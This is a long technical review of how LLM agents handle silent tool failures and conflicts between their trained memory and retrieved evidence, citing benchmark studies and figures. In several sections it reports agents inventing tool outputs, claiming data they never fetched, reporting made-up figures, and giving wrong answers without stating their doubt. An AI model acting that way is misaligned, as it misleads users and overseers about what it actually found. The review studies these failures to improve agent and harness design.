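Some agents call tools in a way that makes it easy for the model to invent the output. The model writes the call as plain text, followed by a label such as "Observation", and the software is supposed to stop it there and insert the tool's output. If it doesn't, the model keeps generating likely text, which may include a plausible tool output. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites a bug report of this kind, and another in which a model wrote that it had data without having called the tool.

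A developer can find many made-up results by checking whether each reported number appears in a tool output or can be calculated from numbers that do. The figure of 191.34 would fail this check.

### Failures that look like results

The check does not help if the tool output is incomplete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately damaged tools to see how agents would respond. In one run, an agent had to add up revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows and gave no error. The agent added correctly and used only numbers from the tool, but it reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00" when the correct total was $48,750.

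*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) calls a failure silent if the call appears to succeed, the returned information is inadequate for the task, and nothing makes this limitation clear to the agent or user. Models handle open failures much better. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions about fictional company records and made every tool call return something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value the tool output did not support, or blamed a restriction that did not exist:

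| Tool output | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Server error or timeout, with status "error" | 0.0% |
| Value redacted, with status "ok" | 45.3% |
| Value corrupted, with status "ok" | 23.3% |
| Value out of date or unavailable, with status "ok" | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing, with status "ok" | 14.0% |
| No data, with status "ok" | 8.1% |
| Cut off before the value, with status "ok" | 3.5% |

The rates for redacted and corrupted values include answers that just repeated the unusable text, such as a bank balance of "#Zx!!", which a user would notice. The model is also old. But the difference between "error" and "ok" is large enough to matter to tool designers.

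Cut-off data did the least harm among the "ok" outputs here, yet Kaynar and colleagues found partial data the most harmful fault, with 38.3% of runs ending in a confident wrong answer. The two tests cut different things. In Sethi and colleagues' test, the one value the model needed was visibly missing. The agent adding up revenue still had plenty of rows, and nothing in them showed that there should have been more. (A later section covers how agents recover from such faults.)

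An empty result is ambiguous in a different way, because it can mean that nothing matches the query or that the server did not understand it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent these four requests to a commercial service for finding people by job and employer:

| Seniority | Employees at company | Results |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
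| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | No limit | 160,884 |

All four returned the code for success. The service uses `vp`, so it found nobody under `vice_president`. It also expects a comma in a range, so when it received a hyphen, it ignored the limit on company size and returned the same count as a search with no limit. A worker might question a result of zero, but 160,884 looks reasonable.

The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary questions that required such searches. The agent tried another search term in only 11 of 94 runs that ended with an empty result, and none of those attempts found any records. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed or that the number was zero. In 12%, it invented a figure. One model wrote that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies", which came from what it had learned in training and not from the service.

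Current models make these mistakes too. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested agents on counting the records that met two or three conditions, using an API that returned a wrong count with a success code. Three versions of GPT-5.6 reported a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of runs.

Extra queries can expose an ignored filter. Suppose that *N*(*F*) is the number of records that meet all the conditions, *N*(*G*) is the number that meet all but the last, and *C* is that last condition. The records in *G* either meet *C* or don't, so a working API must satisfy:

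$$N(F) + N(G \text{ and not } C) = N(G)$$

If an airport API has 1,000 flights on record and ignores a filter for delays, it will return 1,000 for a query that counts delayed flights and 1,000 for a query that counts flights without delays. The counts add up to 2,000, which is more than the number of flights on record, so at least one is wrong.

Warning the models about the discrepancy had little effect on most of them. Across seven open models, wrong answers fell only from 74.0% to 70.1% when the software attached a warning. Wrong answers fell to 1.7% when the software withheld any count that failed the check. But agents then mostly answered that they could not determine the number, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. On six kinds of fault that the researchers devised later, the check still let through wrong answers in 24.5% of cases.

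### What a schema can check

Software can check each tool call, tool output or report against a schema and reject it if a field is missing, a number appears as text, or a value is not on a list of permitted terms. Many failures that would otherwise go unnoticed then produce an error. Li and colleagues sent slightly wrong values to services from 27 companies and got an error in all 111 cases where the value broke a rule in the schema. When the rule appeared only in the written description, 44 of 61 wrong values failed silently. The researchers have ties to Monid, whose system checked the requests, but they published a record of every call.

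Listing a field's permitted terms in the schema helps the model as well as the software. One service described its department field only with the example "executive", and models chose a term the service did not recognise in all 88 attempts. When the schema included the full list, they made no such mistakes in 89 attempts.

Strict schemas for tool calls are less useful when an API packs several filters into one text field, because the schema then requires only that the field contain text. When Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine public APIs, strict schemas reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 28.6%, and most of the remaining errors involved such combined filters.

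No schema of this kind can tell whether a value comes from the right record. Suppose the airport worker has to report a year and a total, both as whole numbers, and returns this:

```json
{"year": 2025, "total": 39500}
```

Both fields are present and have the right type, so the report passes. But 39,500 is the total for 2024. If the worker also reports the 2024 figure correctly, the orchestrator will conclude that traffic did not change. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests how well models turn documents into JSON, therefore treats matching the schema as "a necessary but insufficient condition for correctness". *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) also scores both the form of the values and their accuracy.

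Asking the worker for the whole record would expose some of these errors. If it reported domestic traffic of 15,700, international traffic of 25,500 and a total of 39,500, the total would be visibly wrong, because the two parts sum to 41,200. But if the worker copied the entire 2024 record and labelled it 2025, the sum would be right and this check would miss the error. It is safer for a program to select the record whose `year` is 2025 and copy it into the report, so that the model never retypes the numbers.

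The schema also needs a way to report failure. If it requires a number, a worker that found none must either break the format or make one up. Sethi and colleagues had the model write a line before each answer stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Every tool output in that test was unusable, so the result doesn't show how often the extra line would make a model reject good data. In the airport example, the schema could accept either a copied record or `not_found`, together with the request the worker sent. The orchestrator could then see the misspelt airport code and correct it.

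## Why a model may follow its memory over the retrieved text

A worker can open the right page, receive the table with all its headers, and still report that the airport had 35.0 million passengers in 2025. The model is repeating an old figure from its training, even though the context contains the newer figure of 41.2 million.

A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability. Its parametric knowledge and its context both affect those probabilities, and the text that comes out carries no label showing which of them produced it. When the two disagree, researchers speak of a knowledge conflict. The model can resolve it either way within a single call, and it may not mention that there was anything to resolve. (The next section covers conflicts that arise over a long search.)

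### The edited-passage experiment

To create such a conflict for study, researchers first ask a model a question without any documents, to see what it remembers. They then edit a passage that answers the question so that it gives a different answer, and ask again with the edited passage in the context. A reply that matches the passage counts as following the context, and one that repeats the first answer counts as following memory.

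Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, put 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places to six models of the time. Their edits ranged from subtle to absurd. They multiplied doses by anything from 0.1 to 10, and a name like Bob Green could become Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface. These are the results for three of the models, with replies that matched neither source left out:

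| Model | Passage wrong, memory right: followed passage | Passage wrong, memory right: followed memory | Passage right, memory wrong: followed passage | Passage right, memory wrong: followed memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |

When a retrieved passage was wrong, GPT-4o usually dropped its own correct answer and followed the passage, but it rarely rejected a correct passage. Claude Opus adopted about half as many wrong passages and was just as good at accepting correct ones, so a model can get better at resisting wrong passages without rejecting more correct ones.

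Wu and colleagues deliberately filled the test with wrong passages, so the 60.8% is not a rate to expect from ordinary web pages. When the passage was right, retrieval raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 46.7% from memory alone to 94.1% with the unedited passage.

### The score margin

Counting replies shows which answer came out, but not how close the other one was. For that, researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers after reading the same prompt:

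$$M = \log P(\text{passage's answer}) - \log P(\text{remembered answer})$$

If the passage's answer has a probability of 0.60 and the remembered one 0.20, the margin is log 0.60 − log 0.20, or about 1.1. The margin is positive when the model favours the passage and negative when it favours memory, though some papers subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. The measure requires access to the model's probabilities, so researchers mostly apply it to open models.

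*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) uses a simple model with two possible answers to show why the passage has to contradict memory. Let *u* be the strength with which memory favours its answer, and *v* the strength with which a passage favours whichever answer it supports. The two add up when the passage agrees with memory and work against each other when it doesn't, so the margin under conflict is *v* − *u*. The probability that the model gives the remembered answer is then:

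$$\text{passage agrees: } \sigma(u+v) \qquad \text{passage disagrees: } \sigma(u-v) \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A model with *u* = 3 and *v* = 2 gives the right answer 99.3% of the time when the passage agrees with its memory, and so does a model with *u* = 1 and *v* = 4. When the passage disagrees, the first model gives the remembered answer 73% of the time and the second only 5%. A developer who tested an airport worker on well-known figures from past years could not tell the two models apart. The first might seem to read tables well when it was mostly answering from memory.

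### What shifts the margin

Models follow a passage less often when they are confident in their memory. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its first answer. For every ten-point rise in that probability, the share of replies that followed the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

That confidence may not be justified. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a paper based on a keynote talk, reports that models resist correction most on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted resistance better than its popularity did. This is a problem for browsing teams, because changing facts are the ones a worker most needs to look up.

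*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found the opposite, that a subject's popularity predicted resistance to the retrieved text and the number of edits to its entry in the Wikidata database did not. But the 450 questions were mostly about facts that hardly ever change, such as a film's director, and the edit counts covered the whole entry instead of the fact in question. The first study's result therefore seems the better guide to passenger totals.

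The passage also has to be plausible for the model to follow it. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg. The original page gave 30 mg. The model used the page's figure when it was 30 mg or had been edited to 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the figure had been edited to 3, 12 or 300 mg.

If workers behave the same way, their memory will help them notice a missing unit, but they are much more likely to overlook a plausible mistake, such as the international figure of 25.5 million.

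How plausible a wrong value seems to a model also depends on the mistakes that model tends to make. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. If a faulty calculator returns 137, a model that tends to make that mistake itself is more likely to accept the result. Across more than ten million trials on twelve models, models were more likely to accept a wrong value when they had already given it some probability. An orchestrator and a worker that run on the same model probably share many such mistakes, so the orchestrator is less likely to catch them.

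The prompt's wording can matter more than any of these factors. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt was in question-and-answer form. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country, it did so 95.0% of the time. The researchers used raw text without chat formatting, so a worker may be less sensitive to wording, but a test with a single wording can't establish how much a model relies on memory.

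Models usually follow the context more often when it is longer or repeats a claim. Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent paragraph that elaborated on it made all 31 models follow the context more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. In Pythia, an older family of models, repeating the statement once raised the rate to between 85% and 97%.

The effect of position is less consistent. When 128 tokens of unrelated text separated the false statement from the question, one Pythia model followed the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%, while a Ministral model became 39 percentage points less likely to follow it. The order of documents can also matter when they disagree. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) cites work by Su and colleagues (2024) in which larger models favoured evidence presented later.

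Adding documents weakens the influence of each one, whether it is right or wrong. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, GPT-4o adopted the wrong passage in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2%. But Claude Opus followed the right passage in 77.8% of cases, down from 90.1%.

A model may rely more on its memory when the prompt shows a picture of a subject instead of naming it. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) told models something false about a famous person, building or artwork, and either named the subject or showed a picture of it. For questions about which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% when it showed a photograph.

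Paraselli and colleagues traced the difference between names and pictures to timing inside the network. When the prompt gives a name, the early layers connect it with the contradicting text and suppress the recall of stored facts. The network takes longer to recognise a picture, and by then recall has already begun. The gap varied greatly between models and questions, and the larger Gemma-3-27B had almost none. Still, a worker may be harder to correct when it identifies something from a screenshot than when it reads the name.

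### How the task changes the right answer

In most of these experiments, the model is supposed to answer from the passage or is left to decide. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflict the same and changed the instructions. They began with questions that had two documented but contradictory answers. To find out which answer a model held in memory, they asked it about each one in several wordings, and kept the question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other.

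The passage for the rejected answer then served as a plausible contradiction. A language model also rewrote passages to create implausible ones, such as a claim that a dance party caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. These are the scores of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on two of the five tasks:

| Instruction | Passage agrees with memory | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with an explanation | Implausible contradiction |
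|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the passage | 78.8% | 47.2% | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| Use only your own knowledge | 82.8% | 48.5% | 28.1% | 62.5% |

The model mistakenly drew on its memory when told to use the passage, and on the passage when told to use its memory. Explaining why the passage's answer was right helped the model follow the first instruction but made it much worse at following the second. When the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage, conflict between the passage and the model's memory made little difference.

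GPT-5.2, a far stronger model, had the same problem. When it was supposed to ignore the passage, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction, and 71.8% with an implausible one. When it was supposed to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage.

Memory can also interfere when a model checks someone else's answer. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers against a reference that it was told to accept. One question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was yes. The answer under review agreed but added bad advice from its passage, including the use of motor oil. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. That objection may be sensible, but the grade was incorrect because the instructions ruled out fact-checking. An orchestrator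 that checks a report against a page could likewise reject a correct figure because it differs from what the model remembers.

### Too trusting or too stubborn

Models seem more likely to follow a document over their memory when the whole passage supports the document's answer. This may explain the difference between two well-known results that Jeripity Venkata contrasts. Longpre and colleagues (2021) only swapped a name in each passage, so the rest of the text still fitted the original answer, and models kept to their memory about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the new answer, and models followed the document about 96% of the time. Fouilhé and colleagues' results support this explanation, since fluent paragraphs made every model they tested more likely to follow the context.

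The way an experiment sets up the conflict also matters. Jeripity Venkata showed five models a single contradicting sentence under three conditions. In the first, the sentence came just before the question. In the second, the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In the third, the model was told to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. These are the shares of replies that followed the sentence:

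| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

Changing only the instruction can change whether a model follows the retrieved text or its memory. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it 100% of the time.

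The second condition is the most relevant to agents because they often write down a guess before they search. Popular facts were the hardest to correct in that condition. GPT-5.5 switched to the new answer for 94.6% of obscure facts but only 71.0% of well-known ones. But the prompt also included a statement that a new source disagreed, so the earlier answer may not account for the whole drop.

In the first column, the models almost always followed the sentence, partly because they often had no firm memory of the answer. Without the sentence, GPT-5.5 answered only 62.0% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 52.0%. But even for well-known facts, both models followed a lone false sentence 98.7% of the time.

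Papers also differ in what they count as a mistake. ClashEval counts following a wrong passage as a failure, whereas a reading test counts it as a success. Together, the results suggest that current models usually rely too much on a single document, and that they rely on it too little mainly when they have already committed to an answer or when the document looks odd. A worker agent that opens the airport's statistics page with no earlier guess in its context will probably report the figure on the page, but this is less certain if its brief mentions 35.0 million.

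### Shifting the choice inside the model

Researchers can also change which source a model follows without changing the prompt. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* by altering the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

They collected questions that a model answered correctly on their own but got wrong after reading a contradicting passage. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, with and without the passage, and averaged them separately. They then chose the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions and subtracted one from the other:

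$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{question only}} - \bar{h}_{\text{passage and question}}$$

When the model next faced a conflict, they added a multiple of this difference to its activations at that layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive *α* moves the model towards its memory and a negative one towards the passage. On a test in which passages contain swapped names, the four models responded as follows:

| Model | Memory answers, before and after steering to memory | Passage answers, before and after steering to the passage |
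|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

Intermediate values of *α* gave intermediate results, so the model's choice seems to shift gradually. The same direction worked on other kinds of conflict, though sometimes only slightly. Steering towards the context also raised Llama's score from 62% to 82% on a test with deliberately false documents, where the model had to use what the documents said. On a test with ordinary retrieved pages, which may be long, outdated or only partly relevant, the score rose only from 23.7% to 25.8%.

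Lou and colleagues interpret the direction as representing a choice between competing sources, but their control experiments only partly support this. The direction still had a large effect and pointed much the same way when they calculated it from passages that agreed with the model's memory, or from irrelevant ones. Some of what they found may therefore be a general tendency to use the context, whether or not it contradicts the model's memory.

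Steering also has drawbacks. On questions that the models had answered perfectly with no contradicting passage, accuracy fell to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the dataset and the direction of steering. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which developers don't have when they rent a model over the internet. And the direction contains no information about which source is correct, so someone still has to decide which way to steer.

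### When following memory is right

A model should not automatically prefer either its memory or the retrieved text. In *TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from two datasets, once from memory and once with 20 retrieved passages. It scored 37.3 from memory and 36.3 with the passages on a measure of word overlap with the right answer. Choosing between the two answers separately for each question raised the score to 42.6.

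Their rule uses two margins. The first is how strongly the model prefers the retrieved answer to the remembered one when it sees only the question. The second is how much more the retrieved answer gains from having the question alongside the passages, which guards against picking a name just because the passages mention it often. The rule accepts the retrieved answer if

$$M_{\text{prior}} + 0.5\,M_{\text{bind}} > -1.5$$

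so the passages can override memory unless memory objects strongly. The rule can't help when both answers are wrong.

Wu and colleagues had tried a simpler method. They compared the model's answers with and without the passage and kept the one it gave with more confidence, after adjusting for its generally higher confidence when it has a passage. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It wrongly followed the passage much less often, but the share of cases in which it wrongly followed memory rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

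Probability theory shows what the ideal choice would be. Suppose a model remembers a value for some fact and gives it a probability of 0.80. It gives the value on the page a probability of only 0.02, and all other values share the remaining 0.18. Suppose also that the page shows this value with probability 0.95 if the value is true, and with probability 0.01 if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of seeing that value on the page, then divides by the sum:

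| True value | Prior | Chance of seeing the page's value | Product | Probability after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page's value | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.0190 | 66% |
| Remembered value | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.0080 | 28% |
| Any other value | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.0018 | 6% |

The page should win, even though the model began with 40 times as much confidence in its memory.

Now suppose that the converter sometimes scrambles tables, so the chance of seeing this value when it is false rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The products become 0.019, 0.040 and 0.009. The page's value now has a probability of 28% and the remembered one 59%, so the model should keep to its memory. The two values are equally probable when that chance is about 2.4%. It can therefore be reasonable for a model to distrust a page when its tools read pages unreliably, even if the page itself is accurate.

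Real models tend to give their memory less weight than this. Kawada and Kellis describe a model's choice between two answers with a similar formula, in which *w* is the weight of the prior:

$$\text{final margin} = w \times \text{prior margin} + \text{effect of the evidence}$$

Bayes' rule requires *w* = 1. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine models, and the weight was lower when a value came from a tool than when a user stated it. In the second case, a model should favour the remembered value over the page's misread one by about 2 to 1. A model with a weight of 0.4 that otherwise followed Bayes' rule would instead favour the misread value by about 4 to 1 and accept it.

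Asking the model to check the number first may not prevent this. On logic problems, models adopted a proposed answer in 93% to 100% of cases even though they had correctly rejected the same answer when asked to judge it. This is another reason to have software withhold a value that fails a check rather than rely on the model to reject it.

The prior in the example also has to be realistic. A probability of 0.80 might suit the year an airport opened, but not its passenger total for 2025, which the model can't have learned if its training ended before then. Suppose the model instead gives the old figure of 35.0 million a probability of 0.05 and leaves the page's value at 0.02. With the unreliable converter, the page's value still ends up at 28%, but the remembered value falls to 4%, and the other 68% goes to values found in neither the page nor the model's memory. So although the worker has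 good reason to doubt the page, it has no reason to report the remembered figure instead.

The worker's best response is to read the figure again in a different way. If a second, independent reading gives the same value, the probability that the page's value is correct in the original example rises from 28% to 88%, even with the unreliable converter. The two readings must not be prone to the same errors, so the worker should open the airport's annual report or take a screenshot of the table instead of fetching the same converted text again.

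## Conflicts between memory and evidence during a search

A model answering in a single call can only weigh its memory against the text in the prompt. A worker on a search also decides what to look for, which results to open and when to stop, and its memory can influence each decision. It then has to retain what it finds through the remaining steps and include it in its report.

Suppose the airport worker first writes in its reasoning that the 2025 total is probably about 35.0 million. It searches for "Airport X 35 million passengers" and finds an old travel article with that figure. It then opens the airport's statistics page, reads 41.2 million, and notes the disagreement. After several more calls to check whether the airport has revised its 2024 figure, it reports 35.0 million for 2025 and 39.5 million for 2024, citing the statistics page for both. The orchestrator calculates that traffic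 fell by 4.5 million, or 11.4%, when it rose by 4.3%.

This worker searched, opened the right page and noticed the conflict. Only a comparison of its report with the page would reveal the error.

### Answering without searching

*Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes agents that answer from memory without searching, even when a question needs outside information. It links this behavior to training that rewards only a correct final answer, so that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer found through research.

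Even an agent that plans a search may not carry it out. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter agent sometimes outlined a search and then answered from memory, often wrongly. In some runs, the plan already contained the answer. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), orchestrators without extended reasoning often stopped at a plausible guess without checking it. Both papers give examples rather than rates. They also concern small models, so the failure may be rarer in the strongest ones.

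Answering from memory is less reliable when the facts are recent. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, without tools, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. On new questions that depended on facts from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2% without tools. A worker that skips the search might give an airport's correct total for 2019, but it has almost no chance of getting the 2025 total right.

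### Searching to confirm a guess

*SciExplore* (2026) found that human experts usually narrow a search with filters and known names, while agents often guess the answer from memory and search mainly to confirm or refute it. Starting from a guess can be efficient if the agent abandons the guess when the evidence is against it.

*LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. In every model examined, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved, and this share passed 60% late in the search. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

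The researchers then removed all the documents that supported the right answers, but left the search tool and the misleading documents in place. Without tools, six models had on average answered 26.1% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they searched the remaining documents, the average fell to 6.2%. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as evidence that agents use search to confirm what they already believe. But the drop also shows agents abandoning correct guesses, rather than sticking to them, when they find no support, which is sometimes reasonable.

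Results on the new questions give clearer evidence that memory inflates scores on older tests. With search tools, 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp, although people solved about 30% of each set.

An agent's memory is no substitute for finding the evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) looked at 366 questions for which some agents had found the key evidence and others had not. Agents that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Memory may still have helped the successful agents choose their queries.

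A vague request leaves an agent more to fill in from memory. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) removed details from users' requests and found that more of the words in the agents' queries then came from outside the request, earlier queries and retrieved documents. The hasty airport brief would leave the worker similar gaps to fill.

A wrong guess can do damage at several points in a search. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents questions about fictional people and events, with small document collections that contained evidence for both a right and a wrong answer. In some runs, the user added a wrong guess and asked the agent to check it. These are the effects of that guess, in percentage points:

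| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in searches that found contrary evidence | Fall in runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but often didn't open it. GLM-5 and Haiku opened it and still answered wrongly more often. Three larger Claude models showed no detectable loss.

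The search tool probably contributed to the GPT results, because it matched keywords and a query containing the wrong name returned documents about that name. The guess also came from the user, so the agents may have been deferring to a person. When the agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. A figure of 35.0 million might therefore do more harm in the brief than in the worker's own notes.

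*Lost in the Maze* (2025) identifies this pattern in traces by counting a run as biased if the agent spends more than half of its tool calls on the same wrong answer. Applying this rule requires knowing the right answer, so it works on benchmarks and in later investigations but can't be used to warn an orchestrator during a run.

### Identify, Solve and Escalate

The worker in the airport example noticed that its figures disagreed, so its main fault came later. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, measured what agents do after such a conflict arises. They tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its loop:

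| Harness | Model | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-ToolOrchestra | Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | Web search, Python |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Web search, page fetching, command line |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 (GPT-5.2 in an appendix) | Web search, command line, file editor, delegation |
| Qwen-Agent | Qwen3.5-9B | Web search, Python |
| Qwen-Agent | Qwen3.5-27B | Web search, Python |

The tasks came in two kinds. In the controlled tasks, the agent received a factual question with two passages that gave contradictory answers. The matching control had the same question with two passages that both gave the correct answer. The researchers used only questions that the model answered the same way from memory in two formats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has no results here because the screening found no such question for it.

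The natural tasks came from GAIA, BrowseComp and MoNaCo, a benchmark whose questions require information from many documents. Each model first answered without tools and then had to say whether it stood by its answer. If it stood by a wrong answer, such as 35.0 million passengers for the airport question, the question went into that model's conflict set. The control set contained questions that the model answered correctly or had no firm belief about.

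GPT-5, acting as a judge, read the traces and the final answers. The scores use counts of runs, written here as *N*.

**Identify** measures whether the agent recognised a problem before its final message. The judge flags a run only if the agent names both sides of a disagreement, admits that a specific belief was wrong, or names a fact it needs and can't find. As in MS-Eval, the score combines precision, *P*, and recall, *R*:

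$$P = \frac{N(\text{flagged, conflict})}{N(\text{flagged})} \qquad R = \frac{N(\text{flagged, conflict})}{N(\text{conflict})} \qquad \text{Identify} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If an agent runs 100 conflict tasks and 100 controls, and the judge flags 60 of the conflict tasks and 20 of the controls, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and the Identify score is 66.7%.

**Solve** measures whether the agent then tried to settle the matter. A flagged run counts if the agent made another tool call after recognising the problem, never repeated an identical call, and finished with an answer:

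$$\text{Solve} = \frac{N(\text{flagged, later call, no repeats, finished})}{N(\text{flagged})}$$

**Escalate** measures whether the user learns of the doubt. It covers only conflict tasks that the agent got wrong:

$$\text{Escalate} = \frac{N(\text{conflict, wrong answer, doubt stated})}{N(\text{conflict, wrong answer})}$$

The airport worker would succeed on Identify because it named both figures. If it repeated no call, it would also succeed on Solve, even though its later calls were about 2024, and it would fail only on Escalate.

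### Noticing a conflict and then dropping it

On BrowseComp, Claude Code scored 90.0% on Identify but 0.0% on Escalate, the share of wrong answers that include a specific statement of doubt. It answered 55.2% of its 116 conflict questions correctly, so about 52 wrong answers included no such statement. GPT-5 also rarely included one, with 1.6% of its wrong answers doing so on MoNaCo and none on GAIA. These statements were far more common for the small Nemotron model, appearing in 22.8% to 68.0% of its wrong answers, depending on the benchmark.

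Across all combinations of agent and benchmark, agents admitted doubt less often where accuracy was higher. Sun and colleagues fitted a curve on which the Escalate rate falls from about 38% at low accuracy to under 10% at high accuracy. They suggest that ordinary training and scoring may be responsible, since an agent can get credit for an uncertain guess but not for reporting doubt.

Agents seem to come across the relevant answers early. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, mentions of the right one peaked in the first 10% of the steps. In runs that ended correctly, mentions of the model's original wrong belief also peaked in the first 10%. Agents thus often had many steps left to compare the answers. But a mention doesn't prove the agent recognised a conflict, because the right answer may have been one of several names in a list. The count also combines the benchmarks, and if it includes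 the controlled tasks, the passages in those tasks would produce early mentions by themselves.

Several features of the study limit what these scores mean:

- **The controlled conflict is partly between documents.** The two passages contradict each other, so the tasks don't isolate a conflict between memory and a page. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 58.4% with consistent passages to 3.2% with contradictory ones, but that drop can't show how strongly it clung to its memory.
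- **The natural sets contain different questions.** Claude Code did better on BrowseComp's conflict questions than on the controls, 55.2% against 44.0%. It had no firm belief about nearly all the questions in the control pool, and these may simply be harder to research.
- **The model and harness always change together,** except for the two Qwen models. The study can't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Code was responsible for the missing warnings.
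- **The judge is strict about wording.** It doesn't count a bare "I don't know" as an admission of doubt, so some of the 52 wrong answers may have been refusals that misled nobody. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 72% of final answers.

GPT-5's Identify score of 0.0% on GAIA may also have a technical cause. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) received only summaries of the GPT models' reasoning. If Sun and colleagues' traces also lacked the full reasoning, the judge could not have detected a conflict that GPT-5 recognised only in the missing text.

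Yang and colleagues found that models also failed to mention the conflict when the tool was wrong and memory was right. They tested 14 models with altered outputs from a search engine, a summarising worker and a calculator. When a model could answer correctly without tools, plausible false search results replaced its answer in 56.4% of cases. For example, all 14 models could correctly name the dog Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to the monkey Albert II after receiving altered results.

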